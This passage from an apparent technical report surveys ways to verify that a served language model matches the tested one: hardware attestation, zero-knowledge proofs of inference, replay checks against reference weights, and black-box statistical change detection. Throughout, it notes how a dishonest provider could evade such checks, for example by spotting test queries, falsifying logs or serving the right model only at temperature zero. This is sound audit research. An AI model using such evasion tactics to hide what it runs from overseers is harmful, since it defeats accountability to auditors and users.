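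A more ordinary problem is that the measurement may not cover every component. A provider could run the tested weights in an enclave while a separate, unmeasured server adds a system prompt or screens the answers. The attestation would be valid, but the user would get a different configuration from the one tested. If users encrypt their requests directly to the enclave, an outside server can't read or rewrite them. The provider then has to put the system prompt, filters and routing rules inside enclaves too, where the hardware can measure them.

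Measuring more of the system also creates more work for the evaluator. Every security patch to the measured software changes its hash, so an exact match fails even if the patch can't affect the model's answers. Someone then has to examine the new version and add its hash to the approved list. For a complex service that changes every day, this may be practical only if the provider publishes its software or gives the evaluator access to it.

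Attackers may also defeat the hardware itself. *BadRAM*, presented in May 2025, describes a practical attack on enclave memory, and Schnabl and colleagues cite it along with weaknesses that others published in 2021 and 2024. If an attacker can break an enclave's protections, a valid signature no longer proves which program produced an answer.

Physical attacks are especially relevant to deliberate substitution, because a provider that owns its data centres can give its staff unlimited time with the hardware. Enclaves often protect a customer from the company that runs the machine, and an evaluator who suspects the provider needs the same protection. Using machines in another company's data centre would separate the people who might want to cheat from those who can open the machines.

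An attestation identifies the firmware and software versions, so verifiers can reject vulnerable versions once a flaw becomes public. Attestations they accepted earlier may still be unreliable. If the flaw was serious enough to allow forgery, an evaluator should treat the affected period like a gap in a log and look for other evidence about it.

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that attestation can reveal routine updates, different configurations for different users and even changes that a provider tries to conceal. They say this works only if the provider sets up the enclave correctly and does not control the whole attestation system. These conditions matter most in a regulatory audit. If the provider chooses the expected measurements, it can approve its own replacement model, so the auditor should record those measurements independently during the test.

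### What a proof of inference establishes

A proof of inference doesn't depend on who owns the hardware. Before the test, the provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which is a short value that fixes them without listing them. A Merkle root can serve as a commitment. For each answer, the provider claims that

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*),

where *W* is the weights, *x* the prompt, *r* a random seed that the provider didn't choose, *F* the exact procedure for running the model and *y* the answer. It then produces a proof, which the verifier checks against *x*, *r*, *y* and the commitment. The verifier never needs the weights.

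A valid proof shows the verifier that the committed weights produced the answer. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else about the weights. To prove an evaluation result, the provider proves that the committed weights produced the answer to every test question and that it calculated the score correctly. A customer can later ask for a proof of a new answer and check that it uses the same commitment.

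The check can be much cheaper than the calculation because a random test exposes almost any mistake. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. Recomputing the product in the usual way takes about *n*³ multiplications. A verifier can instead pick a random list of numbers *v* and check whether

*A*(*Bv*) = *Cv*,

which takes about 3*n*². For *n* = 4,096, this is roughly 1,400 times less work. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime *p*, so that every result is a remainder after division by *p*, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*.

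In this simple version, the verifier still needs both tables. Many proof systems use a related method called sumcheck, which uses the verifier's random choices to reduce a claim about a whole table to a claim about one number calculated from it. The provider then proves that this number agrees with the commitment. So that the two sides don't have to exchange messages, the provider's software derives the "random" choices by hashing the proof so far, which prevents the provider from choosing convenient ones.

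Modular arithmetic can also create a loophole. Because 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7, a carelessly designed system working modulo 7 could accept the false claim that 3 × 4 = 5. Designers have to prove that every number stays within a range where this can't happen. The procedure must also specify every rounding decision, because the results of ordinary GPU calculations can vary with the order of additions. Proof systems therefore often replace the usual calculations with whole-number versions, which may behave differently from the originals.

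The commitment still has to match the model that was tested. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves each layer of a model separately so that many machines can share the work, includes an explicit step where the verifier compares the commitment with the announced model. As with a hash, the evaluator has to record the commitment at the time of the test. Otherwise, a later proof shows only that the provider used some fixed set of weights.

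### From small models to 400 billion parameters

In 2024, South and colleagues applied such proofs to evaluation in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zk-SNARKs*. A zk-SNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that the verifier can check without exchanging messages with the prover. Schnabl and colleagues considered this approach orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. In early 2025, *TopLoc* estimated that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days and checking it another 18.

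Other systems were already faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.36 seconds to check the proof. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that can prove an entire answer from a 32-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Solberg calculates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long per parameter and token.

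Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that ran on a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick. The model has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. FlashProve handled about 111 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, in batches of 24 passages of 1,024 tokens each, or about 221 seconds per batch.

| System | Model | Proving time | Are the weights hidden? |
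|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens; 398 seconds for 16,384 | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion parameters | About 221 seconds for 24 passages of 1,024 tokens | Yes |

These times can't be used to rank the systems by speed, because they come from different hardware and the proofs cover different things. A Sable proof covers every generated token, the random choices between possible tokens and the rule for when to stop. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof covers only one token by default. That token is the model's most likely continuation of the passage. An optional setting checks every token of an answer but is less strict about which tokens it accepts. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and if a provider cuts an answer short, the shorter answer still passes. Solberg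 built a competing system, so Anthropic might describe these trade-offs differently.

FlashProve's result comes from an openly available model that a third party had quantized to four bits. The result shows that zero-knowledge proofs can work at a scale that would have seemed impractical in early 2025, but it doesn't let customers verify answers from Anthropic's Claude models.

Commercial claims need more caution. In August 2026 the company Attestable announced $20 million in funding and claimed to have made zero-knowledge proofs of inference practical. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company described its benchmarks as alpha results from one GPU, with a limit of 16,000 tokens and whole-number arithmetic for part of the calculation. For comparison, it cites a 2025 preprint's figure of 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor core,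 but doesn't explain how the figure was obtained.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to provide proofs for closed commercial services without changing their normal software or revealing their hidden prompts. This would remove the need for a whole-number replacement model and could cover part of the configuration beyond the weights. The evidence is preliminary. Song, an independent researcher, reports that one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. A much faster demonstration on a 30-billion-parameter model used public weights, and the argument that the newer method hides private information is partly unfinished.

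### Where proofs fall short

A proof applies to the exact procedure it describes, which may not be the model that evaluators tested. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a standard collection of text. Two versions of a model can get similar scores even when their outputs differ. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, but one of them began 527 answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. An evaluator who wants to rely on proofs should therefore test the whole-number version, because the proofs cover that version's outputs.

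Each Sable proof also reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them, so the system currently suits open models. One proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 mebibytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. This is reasonable for an auditor but inconvenient for a chatbot user. A FlashProve proof hides the weights and is about 18.8 megabytes.

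Software errors are another risk. Solberg estimates that a cheating provider would need around 2¹⁰³ attempts to get a false Sable proof accepted, but the estimate assumes that the program implements the method correctly. FlashProve's designers checked the mathematical argument for their method by computer but only tested the program that implements it. An independently written verifier would provide some protection, since the same bug is less likely to appear in both programs.

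Some researchers reduce the computation needed by proving less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a system that commits to the model's intermediate results in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along one path through the network, which a verifier can check in about 12 milliseconds. But checking only selected values can miss a change elsewhere, just as a random sample of blocks can miss a small edit to a weight file. The system also exposes the weights along the path.

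At present, full proofs are more practical for audits than for every answer a service gives. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. Proving 500 such requests in an evaluation would cost about $32 and take one GPU nearly 13 hours. Proving every answer a service gives would take 41 to 50 times as much computing time as generating the answers, which would be too expensive for most commercial services.

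A provider could instead prove a small random sample of its answers. If proving an answer takes 50 times as much computing time as generating it, proving one in every 1,000 would add about 5% to the total. The provider would have to commit to the weights in advance, and someone else would have to choose which answers to prove after users had received them. Otherwise, the provider could use the tested model only when it expected a check.

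## Re-running a sample of outputs against a reference copy

An evaluator who has a copy of the tested weights can check a service without a cryptographic proof or special hardware. In replay verification, they take requests that users sent months after the test, run them on the copy and compare the results with the answers users received. The method needs few resources, but somebody outside the provider's serving team has to hold the weights, and the provider has to keep an honest record.

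### Logging, sampling and recomputing

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed such a system to catch intruders who smuggle a model's weights out of a data centre by hiding them in its answers. It would also reveal many other changes to the model. An evaluator could adapt it as follows:

1. At the time of the test, the evaluator or a trusted third party stores a copy of the weights and records its hash.
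2. The provider logs every request and answer, along with the software version and the random seed it used.
3. Someone other than the provider picks a random sample of log entries.
4. A separate server runs these entries on the reference copy.
5. People investigate any difference that is too large to be innocent.

Rinberg and colleagues assume that nobody can alter the log, that an attacker can't predict which entries the checker will pick, and that the checking server is uncompromised.

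Checking an answer takes less compute than writing it, because a model writes one token at a time, while a checker already has the whole answer and can process every token at once. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that checking is three to five times faster, which implies that it takes 20–33% of the original compute. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) claim in *VeriLLM* that it takes about 1%. Their formula sets this percentage equal to the prompt's share of all tokens, so the claim holds only if answers are about 99 times as long as their prompts. Either amount of compute is practical for a small sample.

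### Who could hold a closed model's weights

Anyone can download a reference copy of an open-weight model. For a closed model, in Rinberg and colleagues' design, the provider keeps the copy on a server isolated from the ones that answer users. This works against accidents and intruders, but not against deliberate substitution by the provider, who could replace the reference copy too.

An audit firm or a government body such as AISI could hold the copy instead, but thieves would then have a second place to steal it from. The checking server is easier to defend than a public service because it only has to receive logs and report results. Rinberg and colleagues suggest it could even have no network connection. The custodian would still need security as good as the provider's, or its copy would be the easiest to steal.

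Several designs reduce what the custodian can see:

- **Split keys.** *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (2026), which concerns financial markets, proposes storing encrypted weights and dividing the decryption key among a committee. No single member could then read the weights, although the committee would have to decrypt them for each check.
- **Enclaves.** *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy tools. They ran an evaluation in an enclave that hid the weights from AISI and the test questions from Anthropic. It took under two hours once both were in place. The trial covered one evaluation, so it says little about keeping a model safe for months.
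- **Partial recomputation.** In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records the values that pass between blocks of the model's layers, and a customer recomputes selected blocks in an enclave.
- **No copy at all.** Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, leave the weights with the provider, which has to prove that its answers to a few randomly timed audit requests stayed close to the committed model.

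### Why honest re-runs differ

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and adds 1.0, 0.04 and 0.04. If it adds from left to right, each 0.04 is lost to rounding and the total is 1.0. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.08, and the total rounds to 1.1.

A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition often depends on how many requests its software is processing together. Other traffic can therefore change the last digits of a calculation, as can a different GPU or software version. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its top-ranked token, and produced 80 different answers.

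Such differences rarely change a token. *MarginGate* (2026) found that the changes occur where the top two candidates are almost tied. But one changed token can alter the rest of the answer, so comparing complete answers would fail many honest providers. A checker avoids this by feeding the provider's answer into the reference copy and checking which token the copy would have chosen at each position.

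Most services also choose tokens partly at random. The random numbers come from a formula that starts from a seed, so a checker who knows the seed and the formula can reproduce them.

### How Token-DiFR scores an answer

Karvonen and colleagues published a method called Token-DiFR in November 2025 that uses the shared seed. For each possible next token *i*, the model computes a score ℓ*ᵢ*, called a logit. The server generates a random number *gᵢ* from the seed, multiplies it by the temperature *T*, and picks the token with the highest total:

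*zᵢ* = ℓ*ᵢ* + *T gᵢ*.

The checker computes the same totals with the reference copy. If *a* is the token the copy would pick and *b* is the token the provider sent, the score for that position is

*δ* = *z*ₐ − *z*_b.

The score is zero when the tokens match. If the copy's totals are 5.02 for *a* and 5.00 for *b*, rounding could easily explain why the provider chose *b*. A gap of 3 would be much harder to explain. The checker caps extreme gaps, averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

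The seed usually leaves only one acceptable token at each position, so the answer is evidence of how the provider produced it. Without the seed, a provider could send many different answers that all look plausible for the model. Karvonen and colleagues report that more than 98% of tokens match between honest runs, but their data include exceptions. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest runs on different serving software matched about 95% of the time, and a four-bit version matched 93%. Because these rates are close, the size of the mismatches matters as well as their number.

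The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens and a temperature of 1. Honest runs used 16-bit weights on A100 or H200 GPUs. Token-DiFR detected four-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens.

AUC measures how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from the quantized model scores higher than a randomly chosen honest batch. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A score with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the strict thresholds an auditor would use, so the researchers also calculated AUC for thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest batches. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check.

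| Change to the model or settings | AUC, 300 tokens | AUC with under 1% false alarms, 300 tokens | AUC with under 1% false alarms, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-bit weights | 0.999 | 0.977 | 1.000 |
| Eight-bit storage of the model's working memory | 0.922 | 0.587 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.498 | 0.498 |
| Wrong random seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The method missed the temperature change because honest runs on different machines varied too much. When the checker used the same GPU type and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. The experiments did not include speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check.

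They also tried the method on five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B, with the temperature set to zero, which removes the need for a seed. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of an eight-bit version, which is what it advertised. The other three differed more. Two of them used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explained much of the gap. A dishonest host could pass a test that only uses temperature zero by serving the correct model just for requests with that setting.

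A match shows only that the tested weights could have produced the answer from the recorded input. If the provider introduces a new system prompt and logs it correctly, the replay will still match, so the evaluator also has to compare the logged prompt with the one used in the test.

### Comparing internal activations

Tokens carry little information, because two slightly different models usually choose the same one. Activation-DiFR instead compares activations, the numbers a model's layers compute along the way. The provider multiplies its list of activations *a*, often more than 4,000 numbers, by a random matrix *P* to get a much shorter list. The checker does the same with its own activations *â* and measures the distance

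*d* = ‖*Pa* − *Pâ*‖.

Random projections roughly preserve distances, so the short lists still reveal a difference. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect four-bit quantization with an AUC of 0.9997, or 0.985 with under 1% false alarms. The provider has to modify its software to save the short lists, but the two sides don't need to share a sampling seed.

Activation-DiFR can't show which model wrote the text. A provider could write an answer with another model, run that answer through the tested model and submit the resulting activations. This would cost more than answering with the tested model, so it would only suit a provider with a reason other than saving money.

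### Exact matches

Both methods need a tolerance, and a provider can hide small changes within it. In June 2026 Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argued that most of the apparent noise is predictable. A checker can reproduce every bit of a calculation if the provider discloses:

- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the quantized form it serves
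- how it divides the model among GPUs
- the versions of its software and any custom code
- how many requests it processed together at each step

The checker also needs the seed and sampling settings to reproduce the choice of tokens. The provider can store a hash of the final activations, which the checker compares with a hash of their own. The check passes only if the two hashes match, so nobody has to decide how much difference is acceptable.

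Cankaya ran the same prompt ten times on each of seven NVIDIA products, including versions of the A100, H100, H200 and L40S, and each product gave identical results all ten times. Results differed between hardware generations, so he wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several GPUs on an ordinary processor. In the feed-forward block of a 4-billion-parameter model, the program matched every value from the A100, L40, L40S and H100. It also matched all 71 million values he compared in an attention block. It did not cover very short inputs on the H100, for which NVIDIA's standard library used a proprietary routine.

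The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier systems. Some software also adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, and that order cannot be reproduced from a record of settings. Cankaya found this in certain routines for quantized weights, including those for Kimi-K2-Thinking. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that 4 of 20 repeated GPU runs differed even with a fixed model and input, but does not yet identify the responsible routine. A provider would therefore need to test its own software for repeatability before an auditor could treat every mismatch as a violation.

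Providers could also make their software repeatable. *Vosti* (2026) describes a serving system designed to produce identical logits regardless of how it groups requests, so the provider would no longer need to record the group size. Cankaya cites an earlier approach that reduced throughput by about 20%, and says that DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its V4 software.

### How many answers to check

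Suppose 1% of a service's answers came from another model, and a check always recognises such an answer. The chance that one random check finds nothing is 0.99. The chance that 300 checks catch at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If a share *p* of answers came from another model, the probability that *k* checks catch at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. The total number of answers hardly affects this probability as long as it is much larger than *k*.

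| Share of answers from another model | Checks for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Many checks can miss a substituted answer. If each check detects one with probability *q*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *pq*)*ᵏ*. In an example from Guo and colleagues, 10% of answers are dishonest and a check detects only 1% of those, so an auditor needs about 3,000 checks.

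False alarms are just as troublesome. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, 300 checks of a completely honest provider have a 95% chance of producing at least one flag. The auditor therefore can't conclude anything from a single flag and has to check whether there are more flags than expected. Averaging scores over thousands of tokens reduces false alarms but can hide a few substituted answers among many honest ones, a trade-off that exact matching avoids.

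The calculation also holds only if the log is complete. A provider could leave out the substituted answers, or replace them in the log with answers from the tested model, so it should commit to the log before anyone chooses the sample. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the data centre's outside connection that hashes all traffic and that both sides can monitor. A separate secure cluster would replay the traffic, so that the checkers never read users' messages directly.

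An evaluator who can't install such a device can send their own requests, keep the answers and look for them in the log. If the provider omits or rewrites 1% of entries at random, 300 of these requests have a 95% chance of exposing it. The requests have to look like ordinary traffic, because a provider that recognised them could log them correctly and falsify other entries.

Random sampling works poorly when a change affects only rare requests. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, 10,000 of them about dangerous chemistry, and another model answers a tenth of the chemistry requests. Only 0.01% of answers are affected, so the evaluator would need about 30,000 random checks. If they could pick out the chemistry requests and sample only from those, they would need only 29. An evaluator worried about a particular danger should therefore check more of the requests related to it. This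 doesn't help them detect a change that depends on something they haven't thought of, such as a secret phrase in the prompt.

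## Detecting change by querying the model from outside

An evaluator without the weights or the provider's help can still check whether a model has changed. They store its answers on the day of the test, ask the same questions months later and compare the two sets. These black-box tests work on closed services, and one comparison often costs less than a dollar. The main difficulty is that random sampling and rounding make answers vary even when nobody has changed the model, so the evaluator has to work out how much variation is normal.

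### Comparing two sets of answers

Checking whether a model's answers have changed is what statisticians call a two-sample problem. Let *P* be the distribution of the model's answers at the time of the test and *Q* the distribution later. The evaluator has a limited number of answers from each and uses them to compute a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if *P* = *Q*. An evaluator who reports a change whenever the p-value is below 0.05 will falsely report one in about 5% of tests of an unchanged model.

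A permutation test gives a p-value without assuming how the answers are distributed. Software pools the old and new answers, splits them at random into two groups and measures the difference between the groups, repeating this many times. If nothing has changed, the difference between the old and new answers should be similar to the differences between the random groups.

Suppose the old answers score 4, 5 and 6 and the new ones score 7, 8 and 9. There are 20 ways to split six scores into an old and a new group of three, and two of them separate the averages as widely as the real split does, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. That is the lowest p-value possible with three answers of each kind, so a test this small can't detect a change at the 5% threshold, however different the answers are. With four of each, the lowest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

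Whole answers are harder to compare than scores. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If *s*(*A*, *B*) is the average count for pairs with one answer from set *A* and one from set *B*, their statistic is essentially

*D* = *s*(old, old) + *s*(new, new) − 2*s*(old, new).

When both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and *D* is close to zero. The old set can come from published weights or from the same service at an earlier date.

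With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the share of real changes it detects) of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking, which adds hidden statistical marks that identify text as machine-written. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. However, it could detect a change using prompts on an unrelated subject. After the researchers trained a model further on computer code, the test detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages.

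In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, where an endpoint is one model served by one company. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as legitimate versions and flagged the 11 endpoints whose answers differed from both. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded that company, but the paper states that nobody shared the work with it before publication.

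The size of a difference did not reliably indicate its practical importance. On a set of programming problems, differences in *D* explained only about 39% of the variation in how far accuracy differed. An evaluator who detects a change still has to check whether it affects the result they care about.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether a service runs the same model as a local copy. The method sends each prompt to the service only once and uses the local copy to generate many answers to the same prompt. It scores every answer, including the service's, by how highly the local copy ranks its tokens. The service's answer then gets a rank between 0 and 1, which is the share of local answers that score lower. If both models are the same, the ranks from many prompts should spread evenly over that range,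 and a standard test checks whether they do.

The rank test detected more substitutions than Model Equality Testing for the same number of queries. It also works with ordinary user prompts, which a provider would find harder to recognise as tests. But it requires the model's weights, so for a closed model only someone who holds a reference copy could use it. That person could also replay logged answers, which is a more exact check, but the rank test needs no log or random seed from the provider.

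### Tracking log probabilities

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called logprobs. These reveal changes that don't appear in the text. If the most likely token's probability rises from 60% to 70%, and that token is always chosen, the text stays the same but the token's logprob rises from −0.51 to −0.36.

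Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, turned this into a very cheap test:

1. The evaluator sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output with its logprobs. They repeat this several times for the old set and again later for the new set.
2. Software lists every token that appears in any response. Services return only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so if a response omits a listed token, the software fills in the lowest logprob in that response. The true value can't be higher.
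3. The software averages each token's logprob within each set. Averaging is necessary because the values fluctuate between identical requests.
4. It then averages the differences over all *n* tokens, where *āᵢ* is the old average for token *i* and *b̄ᵢ* the new one:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*āᵢ* − *b̄ᵢ*|.

5. A permutation test shows how often random splits of the pooled responses give a value at least as large as *S*.

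For example, if one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and another's from −1.20 to −1.00, *S* is (0.12 + 0.20)/2, or 0.16.

A one-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because further training and quantization usually change weights throughout a model, so almost any output shifts slightly. The longest prompt tested, at 33 tokens, improved detection by only about one percentage point.

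The TinyChange benchmark measures sensitivity using 58 altered variants of each of five open-weight models, which range from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each variant comes from training the model on between 1 and 512 further examples, removing some of its weights or adding random noise. Each test compared ten responses from the original with ten from a variant. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

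| Method | What it compares | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Repeated benchmark | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Answers of 50 tokens to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

Logprob tracking's advantage over the algebra questions is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures, so its low cost is the stronger argument for it. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one response per prompt each hour. Ten responses per prompt each hour would cost ten times as much, still only about $1.40 a year for logprob tracking.

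The method could detect a single step of ordinary training. It did less well with LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. The benchmark covered only small models, so it doesn't show whether the method is as accurate on the largest commercial ones.

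### Hourly monitoring of 189 endpoints

Because each request cost so little, Chauvin and colleagues could monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers. They collected more than 1.7 million responses over more than four months. Every hour, software compared two adjacent sets of 24 responses. The researchers had no list of real changes to check the results against, so they set a strict rule that flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

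| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Combined years of monitoring | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
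| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| All | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

The lack of detected changes is stronger evidence of stability for OpenAI than for Hyperbolic. If Hyperbolic's endpoints changed at the average rate, independently of one another, there would be about a 21% chance of seeing no changes in 1.8 years of monitoring. For OpenAI's 6.9 years, the chance would be about 0.3%, so its endpoints probably had fewer large shifts than average. Smaller changes could have stayed below the threshold. One of the OpenAI snapshots without a flagged change was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, whose system_fingerprint value changed constantly in the following year's study.

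Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which made up most of the sample. Users might expect these models to be especially stable because their weights are public. Two of the 37 may be duplicates, because the same changes appeared in the free and paid versions of two models.

The researchers asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The researchers could not determine the causes from the data either. At one Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in the tokenizer.

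The method also depends on logprobs, which most services don't offer. When the researchers sent requests to every endpoint on OpenRouter, 710 responded, and 164 of those (23%) returned logprobs.

### Prompts with two almost equally likely answers

A related method gets similar sensitivity from text alone. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts whose two most likely next tokens are almost tied. If the logits of these tokens differ by *d* and the temperature is *T*, the model picks the higher one with probability

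1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)).

The probability is 50% at an exact tie. If an update moves *d* from 0 to 0.05, the probability rises to about 51% at a temperature of 1, and an evaluator would need more than ten thousand answers to detect the change reliably. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to about 99%, so a handful of answers is enough.

To find prompts for which the model's top answers appear tied, the researchers send short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce different answers. Exact ties should be extremely rare in theory, but rounding and variation between runs make apparent ties common. They store 50 answers to each of five prompts, and each later check needs only three new answers per prompt.

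This method reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered versions of nine open-weight models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing reached 0.61 at a similar cost. The researchers found suitable prompts for 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how far they searched. An evaluator has to find these prompts while the tested version is still available, because a prompt that produces a tie in one version may not do so in the next.

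The researchers also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog explains one of them, recording that on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. This confirms that the method can detect a real substitution, but the other seven changes have no comparable confirmation.

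### False alarms from repeated testing

A 5% threshold is reasonable for a single comparison, but an evaluator who monitors a service repeats the comparison many times. A year has 8,760 hours, so hourly tests of an unchanged model would produce about

8,760 × 0.05 = 438

false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one on the first day is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%.

A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. To limit the chance of any false alarm during the year to 5%, each p-value would have to be below 0.05/8,760, or about 0.0000057. With ten old and ten new responses, there are 184,756 possible splits, and a permutation test can't give a p-value below 2/184,756, or about 0.000011. The evaluator would need more responses per test, because otherwise they would never report a change, even if the provider had installed a completely different model.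 The 12-standard-deviation rule in the field study avoided this problem and kept alarms rare, but the researchers did not calculate its error rate.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, offer a better solution, a sequential test that controls the error over the whole period of monitoring. The evaluator first chooses a behaviour that a program can score from 0 to 1, such as toxicity. They start with an imaginary stake of 1 and bet that the scores have changed. For each prompt, software multiplies the stake by

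(1 + *φ*(*b*) − *φ*(*b*′)) / e^*ε*,

where *b* is the score of the old model's answer and *b*′ that of the new model's. The function *φ* is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts which scores to bet on, and its values stay between −½ and ½. The tolerance *ε* is the largest change that the evaluator is willing to ignore.

The test measures change as the largest average gap between *φ*(*b*) and *φ*(*b*′) that any permitted network could find. If this gap is at most *ε*, the fraction's numerator averages at most 1 + *ε*, which never exceeds e^*ε*. The stake therefore can't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Because this limit covers all checks together, the evaluator can check after every prompt and report a change as soon as the stake reaches 20. If a real change makes the stake grow by a steady 1% per prompt, it reaches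 20 after about 300 prompts.

The researchers tried this test on three open-weight models after removing their safety training in stages. With the tolerance set to zero, it detected almost 80% of even the least altered Llama 3 checkpoints within 2,000 answers, and the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

They also showed how an evaluator might choose *ε*. Changing only Llama 3's sampling settings moved its toxicity scores by a distance of 0.0038, so they used that as the tolerance. The test still detected all five versions of the model that they had trained on unrelated tasks. One of these, trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, produced more toxic text than a version someone else had trained to refuse less.

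The test sends every prompt to both the old and the new model. If the old version is no longer available, the evaluator can use only prompts whose answers they stored, and may run out of them before the stake reaches 20. A stake that stays low also doesn't prove that the change is smaller than *ε*, because there may have been too few prompts to detect a larger one. To show that a result has stayed within a margin, the evaluator needs a test designed for that purpose.

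### A detected change and its cause

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, combine sequential evidence with continuous monitoring. Their system, Stability Monitor, makes 800 short requests to an endpoint and stores the answers as a baseline fingerprint. Every few hours it collects another fingerprint, compares it with the baseline and adds the result to the accumulated evidence. When it detects a change, it replaces the baseline with the latest fingerprint.

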